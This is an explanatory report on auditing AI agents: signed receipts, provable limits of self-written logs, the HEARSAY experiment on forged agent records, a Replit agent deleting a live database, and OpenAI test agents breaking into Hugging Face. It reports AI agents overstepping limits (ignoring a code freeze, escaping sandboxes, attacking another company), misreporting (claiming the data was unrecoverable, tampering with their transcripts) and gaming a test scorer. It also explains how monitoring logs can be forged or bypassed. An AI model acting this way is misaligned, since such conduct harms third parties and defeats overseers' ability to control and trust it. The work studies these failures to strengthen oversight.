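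Each receipt after the first also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, which makes the receipts a hash chain. If *r*ₙ is the content of receipt *n* and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, then

*h*₀ = *H*(*r*₀) and *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Editing receipt 5 changes *h*₅, so it no longer matches the copy in receipt 6. Deleting receipt 5 leaves a gap in the numbering. But whoever holds the signing key can rewrite receipt 5, then recalculate and re-sign all the later ones so that the new chain passes every check. The key holder can also delete the last few receipts, because no later receipt refers to them.

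A checkpoint, which is a signed note of the latest receipt's number and fingerprint, can expose both tricks if an outsider has kept a copy. Without a checkpoint, Toraman requires the checking software to report that it can't determine whether the end of the chain is missing.

The charity can also register its receipts in a public log that someone else runs. Toraman's design uses SCITT, an IETF architecture for such logs. The log's operator checks that the named issuer signed the submission and that the receipt inside it is genuine, adds the receipt to a list from which nobody can delete entries, and returns a signed proof of registration. If the charity later rewrites the receipt, the original is still in the log. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people. Someone has to compare the log's successive states to catch this, and Toraman's design does not assign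 anyone that job.

Registration is still mostly a plan. Toraman says that no one has published a reproducible demonstration of registering these receipts in an outside log, and that the existing software leaves out information such a log requires. Farley reports a working proof of concept with Rekor, a public log associated with the Linux Foundation. A Rekor entry would show that a receipt existed by a certain time, which would make backdating harder.

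### What a valid receipt leaves open

A valid receipt shows that someone with the signing key issued this record and that nobody has changed it since. According to Toraman, it does not show any of the following:

- that the agent was right
- that its inputs were true
- that a named person approved the action beforehand
- that the downstream system succeeded
- that any physical effect occurred

If the £40,000 invoice were a forgery, the receipt for paying it would look just as valid. The policy fingerprint can identify which rules the software recorded, but it can't show whether they were sensible or whether the charity had put them into force.

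The issuer fills in the approver's name as ordinary text, so a receipt that names a finance director who never saw the payment passes the same checks as one that names the director who approved it. The times on the receipt don't help, because the issuer chooses those too. For stronger evidence, the director would have to sign her own decision about this exact payment with her own key. Toraman's draft does not define a format for that. Such a signature would show only that someone used her key, so the charity would still need other evidence that it was her.

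"Executed" means only that the software sent the request or tried to send it. Suppose an agent tells a warehouse robot to put a crate on a shelf. A manager may have approved the move and the robot's controller may report success even though the crate is on the floor. Toraman treats the approval, the controller's report and the position of the crate as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

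Someone on the IETF's SCITT mailing list proposed a field for physical completion that would default to "none". Toraman rejected it, partly because a reader could not tell whether the issuer had considered the question or had never heard of it.

### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao approaches the problem from the other end, by starting with what an organisation says about its agent. In an invented case, a firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in a legal matter and email them, and states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't say what counts as approval, which period it covers or where the evidence is. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

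- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a permission, called a grant, for each such email. The firm's authorisation server, which is separate from the agent, issues and logs the grants. Each grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent.

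The auditor receives the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway through which all external email passes. She can return one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if they cover every email and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and she must name the missing record.

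Zhao then works through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Finding | Verdict on the March claim from this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Only the agent's settings, which let it email anyone and include an approval step | They show what the agent could do, not what it did | Undecidable |
| B. For email 19, all three logs agree, and the server shows that a user called Alvarez approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Undecidable until the auditor has matched all the others |
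| C. For email 23, to a press address, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the complete grant log contains no grant | This email broke the policy | Contradicted |
| D. For email 31, the agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration has destroyed the grant log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | Undecidable |
| E. The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and chained log contains three | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the account | Undecidable |

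The auditor finds no grant of permission for email 23 or email 31, but she can report a violation only for email 23, because a grant for email 31 may have been in the part of the log that the firm lost. She should report that loss as a record-keeping failure, not as an unauthorized email.

The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A client who read only the original sentence would probably expect more than P-7 requires.

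### Why one exception is enough

The auditor needed one email to contradict the claim, but would need all of them to support it. Zhao uses a simple model to prove why. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records, and may leave actions out but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, together with its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

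**Lemma 1.** If two worlds produce the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule applied to those records must return "undecidable" in both.

*Proof.* The rule has the same input records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because the claim is true in the other, so it must be "undecidable".

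Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only this log can't tell which happened, just as the trustee couldn't tell from the ledger whether the treasurer had read the bank's warning.

Three corollaries follow:

1. **Coverage.** If the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing the independent records, no sound rule can support the claim.
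2. **Authorisation.** If the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, and the independent records do not show this for some action, no sound rule can support the claim. The audited party's own note of an approval could be the same whether or not anyone gave it.
3. **Integrity and completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's entries do not help, because they can all be in order when an entry is missing.

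The third corollary also applies to Toraman's receipts, including registered ones. The public log can show that the charity submitted these receipts, but not that it submitted all its receipts. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted omissions and fabrications, and a hash chain kept by the harness, the software that runs the agent, flagged none of them.

Contradicting the claim is easier because the records rule out that email 23 complied with the policy, whatever the agent did with its other emails. The auditor does need one record, the log of grants, to be complete, as did the regulator looking for accounts that a charity never filed. If P-7 banned all emails to the press, the gateway's entry and proof that the agent had sent the email would be enough.

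The model assumes more independence between record-keepers than the firm has. Other teams in the same firm run the authorisation server and the gateway, and a determined manager might persuade them to delete an entry. Under Toraman's classification, such teams have separate roles within one organisation and don't count as independent. The log from the recipient's mail server would be better evidence, but the auditor may have no right to see it.

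A firm that can't support a claim about every email could make a weaker claim based on a random sample. If at least 1 per cent of the emails in the gateway's log broke the policy, a random sample of 300 would have at most about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no violation. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of emails broke the policy, provided that the log was complete. Zhao does not cover sampling and has not yet tested the method on a real agent.

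### A click, a grant and what the approver understood

The agent's log for email 23 contains a click under Alvarez's user name. The click does not satisfy P-7, because nothing outside the agent's own software verifies that Alvarez clicked or that the window showed this recipient and attachment. An IETF working group's draft on agents' identities, which Zhao quotes, states that confirmations like this click "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server.

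The auditor has found that the firm lacks the permission its policy requires. Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email. If the firm wanted to discipline Alvarez, it would also have to ask what Alvarez intended, and the click might be useful evidence of that.

In the $69 flight upgrade case, a payment system that required a grant naming the amount could have refused the $209 charge before any money moved. Zhao similarly recommends that the firm's gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email.

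A genuine grant of permission may also fail to reflect what the user wanted. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent's software standing permission to use the shop's checkout, so the shop receives a valid request. The shop has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

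Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records. The AI company would turn the user's instruction into explicit limits, such as "no purchase", and sign them after the user approved them. The shop would check those limits before taking payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of these records, but it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limits.

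Neither a click nor a grant shows what the approver understood. Email 19 met every condition of P-7, yet no log shows whether Alvarez opened the attachment. The grant identifies the file by its fingerprint, from which a person can't tell what the file contains. The Utah courts' logs of approved warrants have the same limit.

Making people approve every email separately might not help. Zhao warns that it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Approving in batches means fewer clicks, but a person who approves forty documents at once may not open any of them. The firm could occasionally insert a request that approvers ought to refuse and count how many refuse it. The firm would learn how carefully approvers usually read, but not whether Alvarez read email 19.

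### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

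Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log written entirely by the agent's own software might therefore satisfy the article, but by the first corollary it could never support the claim that a person approved every email. Article 14 is more relevant to what the approver understood, but a log of clicks is not evidence that the firm complies with it. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so they may not apply to the firm's email agent.

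In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. Its official text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is the version as introduced, so its duties are proposals, not law. The bill is largely about competition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require certain online platforms to admit agents that users choose, impose on those agents duties of care for users' data, and require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission.

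According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority to an agent, and to keep auditable records of its actions. But the bill would not expressly require companies to link their records from the user's instruction to the final result, which the shirt buyer needs. NIST has separately begun work on agents' identities and permissions, but proposes to start with agents that operate inside a single organisation.

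### Settling disputes or checking paperwork

Farley argues for receipts because an ordinary log requires trust in whoever runs it, since that person can silently alter or omit entries. Receipts largely solve the problem of alteration, provided that outsiders hold copies or checkpoints. They help less with omissions, but many disputes don't depend on whether entries are missing. A supplier may want to know whether the charity's agent sent a payment request on Monday, or a customer may want to know which version of a policy the software recorded. One authentic receipt is often enough to settle such a question.

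A receipt is most convincing when it counts against the company that issued it. A company that has signed a receipt marked "executed" can hardly deny that its software tried to make the payment, unless it claims that someone stole its key. When the company relies on the same receipt in its own defence, the other side can fairly reply that the company wrote it. Registering the receipt at the time of the action at least shows that the company didn't invent the story afterwards. A similar record would have helped the directors of Trans Union, who told the court about conditions that did not appear in their minutes.

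In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, identified a danger in this kind of checking. He described how audits had spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors often could not judge the medical care or teaching, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling quality. Organisations responded by building systems that auditors could examine. A successful audit could then reassure the public even if no one had looked closely at the work.

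The email claim is open to the same objection. People who hear that a person approves every external email presumably expect someone to read the emails. P-7 requires a grant that names a recipient and a fingerprint, because a server can record those. If Alvarez approved every grant within a second and read nothing, the firm could still get the verdict "supported" for March. Zhao's worksheet does list, under "out of reach", what Alvarez understood, but a firm that advertises the verdict may not publish the worksheet with it.

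Power's objection has more force against records of approvals and policies than against records of actions. Approvals and policies are controls, and a control can exist on paper without doing anything. The gateway's entry for email 23 records an action. It is evidence that a document went to a press address, which would be useful to a client whose secrets were in that document.

An auditor can partly answer it by reading some of the emails. If she draws thirty from the gateway's log and finds that Alvarez approved three that clearly should not have been sent, she knows the approval step isn't working, even if every grant matches. But she would need access to the documents and enough knowledge of the legal matter to judge them, and this review takes far more work than having software compare three logs.

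## The Hearsay experiment: whether an agent's record can be checked

The auditor in Zhao's email case had three logs, two of them from outside the agent's own software. Someone investigating a coding agent usually has only the record its harness wrote. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether a reader who wasn't there could check such a record without trusting the harness. The name comes from the rule of evidence that a party to a case can't use its own out-of-court statements to prove something in its favour.

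### Fourteen tasks, five harnesses and two sets of books

Dai and colleagues used five harnesses for programming agents. People normally supervise three of them (aider, cline and opencode) and let the other two (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) run unattended. The agents had fourteen repair tasks. Eight re-created faults from real production systems, such as a trial mode that should have changed nothing but still wrote data. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from open-source projects. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

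Every harness attempted every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for a total of 140 runs, and twice more with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 on aider and the two SWE-agent harnesses. Every run took place in a sandbox, a closed environment that kept its own log of model calls, processes and file changes, so the researchers could compare that log with the harness's record.

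Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then read the harnesses' records. The researchers also gave them the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault, and say whether the agent had fixed it. In separate sessions they had to say whether anyone had altered the record. Thirty-three volunteers did parts of the same work.

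The readers had to quote passages to support their answers, and a program labelled each quotation by who had written it. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". The program counted the tool's output as corroboration and the agent's sentence as narration. It used a stricter label, "independently witnessed", for material that the harness had not written.

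### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. None kept one, and only three had part of what was needed. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal use. Cline, for example, keeps an append-only audit log but rewrites or deletes its session records.

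Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every score. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no such record. Volunteers agreed with 26 of the 33 scores they checked, but none of those scores were on this point. The finding therefore depends mainly on AI models that may have missed something in a large body of code. It also covers only frameworks whose code is public, which excludes Claude Code.

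### A valid chain over a false record

The researchers modified aider to write false records while it ran, to test what a hash chain could expose. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, stating that the agent had rerun all the tests and all had passed. The hash chain over the harness's own record verified in all 28 runs.

Zhao cites this experiment beside the proof that signed logs cannot show what they omit. All 28 records had integrity, since nobody changed an entry after aider wrote it. But 14 were incomplete, and the other 14 described a test run that had not occurred.

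Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph in its answer on all 14 of those records, though it labelled the paragraph as the agent's own account. When the researchers asked it whether each record was faithful, it picked out the paragraph every time. A suspicious reader could notice that the record contained no output from the supposed tests. An omitted reply was much harder to detect. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 records with an omitted reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

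### Readers who find the fault and miss the forgery

The researchers also edited copies of 115 records from the first set of runs. They deleted an entry in 46, changed one in 28 and invented one in 41. The table compares how well readers named the fault in the original runs with how well they noticed these alterations. Its last two columns cover the quotations readers gave as evidence.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies | Quotations the reader called corroborated | Quotations the rules counted as corroborated |
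|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | not measured | not measured |

The records were useful for diagnosis. With only the final code, the three models named the fault in 17, 14 and 3 per cent of runs. But the models could name the fault without knowing much about how the agent had worked. A typical run had four distinct actions on the relevant files, and the models' reconstructions typically recovered only 33 to 40 per cent of them.

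Claude's false-alarm rate was only 5 per cent, but even that would cause trouble in a large organisation. If one record in a hundred were false and Claude read 10,000 records, it would flag about 49 of the 100 false ones and more than 500 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini caught more forgeries mainly because it was more likely to call any record altered. Some of its false alarms came from placeholders that the researchers had inserted where records contained repetition.

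These detection rates depend on how good the forgeries were. The researchers improved their editing program until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. Cruder forgeries would be easier to catch. The researchers sometimes changed a test's verdict but left the error messages below it in place, so a more careful forger might be harder to catch.

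The models also overrated their evidence, Claude by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. Even the rules' lower figures are generous, because the rules count a tool's output as corroboration although the harness recorded it and could have changed it. Only 16 to 22 per cent of quotations came from material the harness had not written, and all of those came from the two documents the researchers supplied. Five volunteers who labelled 100 quotations agreed with the rules on 82. When they disagreed about who had written a passage, they nearly always thought the rules were too generous.

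In these runs, most of the quotations accompanying the diagnoses showed only what the harness had selected for filing. A manager who receives a correct diagnosis with a dozen such quotations could reasonably, but mistakenly, assume that they prove it.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a log that the harness does not write. Any harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they put a logging program at each of those points. One stores every request to the model and every reply, and the other stores every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to the log, which accepts new entries but no edits, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

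Software then compares the outside log with the harness's record in both directions, much as a financial auditor compares a bank statement with a ledger. To test completeness, it looks in the record for each message, tool request and tool output in the outside log. Anything missing from the record is an omission. To test occurrence, it looks in the outside log for each item in the record. An item with no match was invented or rewritten.

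| Test | Alterations exposed | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, false as it wrote | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the best evidence. Most of the harnesses' records contain some genuine text that has no direct match in the outside log, so the comparison needs exceptions for it. The researchers wrote some of those exceptions after reading the DeepSeek records. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records instead of 1. They therefore fixed the rules and exceptions before the first GPT-5.5 run, and the check still detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms.

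A check that never flags anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the outside log of a different run, and the check flagged every one. The last two rows of the table include 140 clean records combined, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2 per cent.

One of the two alterations it missed changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so it does not appear in the model traffic log. The process log contains the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, but not the text the program printed.

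The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and the outside log and asked it to get one invented entry past the check in each of 100 records. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new wording but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line fix to the check that caught all of the next 50. The stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

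### Requests that SWE-agent did not keep

SWE-agent's records had gaps even though the researchers had not altered it. When the model asked for several tools at once, SWE-agent refused, told the model to try again, and saved neither the request nor the refusal. It did the same when a request included a setting it did not accept. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool requests were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of the 28 runs. Of the missing requests, 21 had been made together with others, 14 had an unaccepted setting, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

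SWE-agent did not carry out the refused requests, so a record could accurately describe every command that ran and still mislead someone who wanted to know what the model had tried to do. Suppose a model asks in one reply to run the tests and delete a folder of customer data. SWE-agent refuses both because they came together, and the model then asks only for the tests. An investigator who finds no deletion request in the record may conclude that the model never made one. A receipt marked "blocked" would prevent this, but only if the software issued one for every refusal.

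A careful reader would be unlikely to notice the gap, since GPT-5.5 wrote no explanations in these runs that might have mentioned a failed attempt. The researchers found the problem by running their completeness check on unaltered records.

The size of the gap also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues classed 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records as misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Four of the 19 records with missing requests did not meet the check's thresholds. A company that tested SWE-agent with Claude might have thought its records nearly complete, then lost many more requests after switching models. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

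### Where the second writer has to stand

The second writer is useful only if the harness can't write to its log or bypass it. In the first set of runs, the harness had access to the database that held the log and could have added entries, though none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two writers separate permissions and blocked every network route except the one through the logging program. No harness connected any other way.

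The company that runs the agent could still rewrite both accounts. The model's provider keeps its own copies of calls, which the company can't change. The researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched the outside log. When they later added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A provider may also have an interest in the result if the dispute is about how its model behaved.

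The log also has to cover the places where results could be altered. In another experiment, the researchers modified the mini-SWE-agent harness so that it replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The test program's exit code revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to replace, and it raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs. In two of the runs the agent had not fixed the fault. Claude correctly said so when given only the harness's record, but when given the log as well, it said that both faults were fixed. The log had made Claude more confident in the false result, even though both accounts got that result from the harness.

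*HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, puts independent witnesses at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory, and handoffs of work between agents. Each witness numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. *HANSARD* acknowledges that this protects only the channels that a witness watches.

The Hearsay tasks were also small. Nearly all the effects of a seven-minute programming job stay inside one sandbox, but an agent that pays suppliers or books flights has effects outside it, and a log of the agent's processes could not show that the money had moved. Because the researchers made the forgeries themselves, their results don't measure how often a harness in ordinary use records something false. The unaltered records contained careless omissions and mislabelled entries, but no sign of deliberate deception.

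Delay and storage are unlikely to be the main obstacles. The logging program delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The outside log needed 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked, though the researchers calculate that 1.1 times would be enough.

### A complete record of an edit nobody reviewed

If the second writer works perfectly and the two accounts match in every detail, the company knows that the recorded actions occurred and that none is missing from the channels it watched. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of the system, from accountability, the ability to determine whether an action complied with the rules and who was responsible for it. A complete record makes this easier to determine, but somebody still has to supply the rules and make the judgement.

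In the Hearsay runs, the researchers answered all of aider's requests for confirmation in advance and set cline and opencode to approve their own actions. A perfect log of those runs would include every change to the code, but no human decision that any particular change was acceptable.

Verifying that the action occurred would not establish the agent's reasons, even if the model had written some down. Dai and colleagues apply the same principle in their scoring, where evidence that a statement was made does not count as evidence that it is true.

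A passing test also would not show that the change was a good one, since an agent can pass a test by breaking the rules. It might have repaired the faulty function, or added a line that returns the expected answer whenever the test's input appears. The log would contain the whole edit in both cases, but someone who understands the program would have to read it to tell which change the agent made.

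## Deleted data and an intrusion: evidence afterwards against prevention

A reviewer can reject an agent's edit to a program before it reaches users. Other actions do harm at once, and a later reviewer can only find out what happened and repair what she can. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company.

### A deleted database

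Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, he repeated this many times, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

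The chat between Lemkin and the agent contained his instructions and the agent's later admission. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it had "violated explicit instructions" and "panicked instead of thinking". Lemkin could check the violation against his own messages and the missing records, but he couldn't check whether the agent had panicked. A language model will usually supply a reason when asked, and "panicked" is the sort of reason a person would give. SaaStr reports a more useful clue, that the agent's database queries had just come back empty, though the chat can't establish that this is why it ran the commands.

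The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the rollback had worked, and Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. So the chat accurately recorded a false statement, and a customer who relied on that statement would have given up on data that still existed. SaaStr calls the statement a lie, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the statement may have been a wrong guess.

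The Stack thought the affair was overblown and criticised Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about the rollback. That is fair as to the size of the loss, but it doesn't justify the deletion. Anyone who excuses the deletion because the data was recovered is judging it by its outcome. The agent had no permission to delete the data, and in its messages it described the loss as permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened. The main fault was already clear, since the agent had been building the app on the live app's database. Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also made restoring data easier, gave the agent the documentation on backups, and added a mode in which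 the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to an enforceable freeze.

### An intrusion and the search for its source

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

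| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and takes it offline. Testing resumes two days later. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system it can't identify. |
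| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, in hours instead of the usual days. They worked out which credentials (passwords and access keys) the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company then closed the route the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Because the attack had run over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

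The log showed Hugging Face that an automated system had attacked it, but not which model was behind the system or who was running it. OpenAI supplied that information on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after discovering the theft. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and might eventually have traced the attack themselves, but comparing the two companies' records linked the cases within a day.

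Some of the harm could not be undone. A stolen password is useless once its owner replaces it, but the agents had also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can take the dataset down, but it can't be sure that nobody else copied the data first.

OpenAI had records that might have helped it prevent the attack if the right people had read them together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or did not act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On-call staff investigating the 27 June alert learned that agents were using a shared server to communicate. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5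 July incident did not grasp how significant the messages were.

A reviewer who now says that OpenAI "knew" is combining facts that different people knew. Whether the on-call staff decided badly on 27 June depends on what they had heard about the events of May and why they thought the test could safely continue. Still, a company can easily restart a paused test, so the staff didn't need to be confident that it was dangerous to have good reason to pause it.

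### Two readings of the motive

By late July the usual explanation was that the agents wanted to cheat. Fortune (2026) wrote that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also says they were trying to find solutions online. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

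In ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended method. Looking at how the test had scored other runs might have solved that problem, whereas getting more flags would not have.

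The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, says none of this effort improved the score. The summary also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI and METR therefore disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest, since both treat the intrusion as part of an attempt to cheat on a test.

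METR's evidence was unusually rich. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Even so, METR qualifies its conclusion with "seemed", for good reasons:

- OpenAI chose the period and agreed the questions in advance. It could also remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says that no unmarked removal affected its conclusions.
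- The transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts were false in places, because agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small and obvious tests of this trick, but a skilful use of it would have been harder to spot.
- Nobody could read so much text in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

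The agents tampered with their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. This is discouraging for the hope that recording alone will improve agents' conduct, just as the trials of police cameras were discouraging for the same hope about officers.

The transcripts are better evidence that the agents went beyond their task than of what each one wanted. One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", before noting that the goal was a solution. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some of the 700 agents involved may have been looking for answers and others for clues about the scorer, and many may only have been following requests. In OpenAI's account, one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.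 The second agent had no authority to approve anything, although its message looks like an approval.

Neither report fully explains why OpenAI's training produced models that behave like this. The question was outside METR's remit. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training had rewarded the cheating. It said this "may have contributed" to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would have to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

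The motive matters because it affects what OpenAI should change. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could keep answers out of their reach. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer on tasks they couldn't do, removing those tasks or letting agents report impossible tasks without penalty would help more. The records support the second approach. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

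### Paying for harm or preventing it

Lawyers and economists have long compared acting before harm with acting after it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, an article from 1984, Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School asked when society should make people pay for the harm they cause, and when it should instead tell them beforehand what precautions to take. Liability can prevent harm too, because people who expect to pay for an accident have a reason to avoid it. Shavell argued that the choice depends on four factors:

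- **Knowledge.** A company often knows more than a regulator about the risks and benefits of what it does. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
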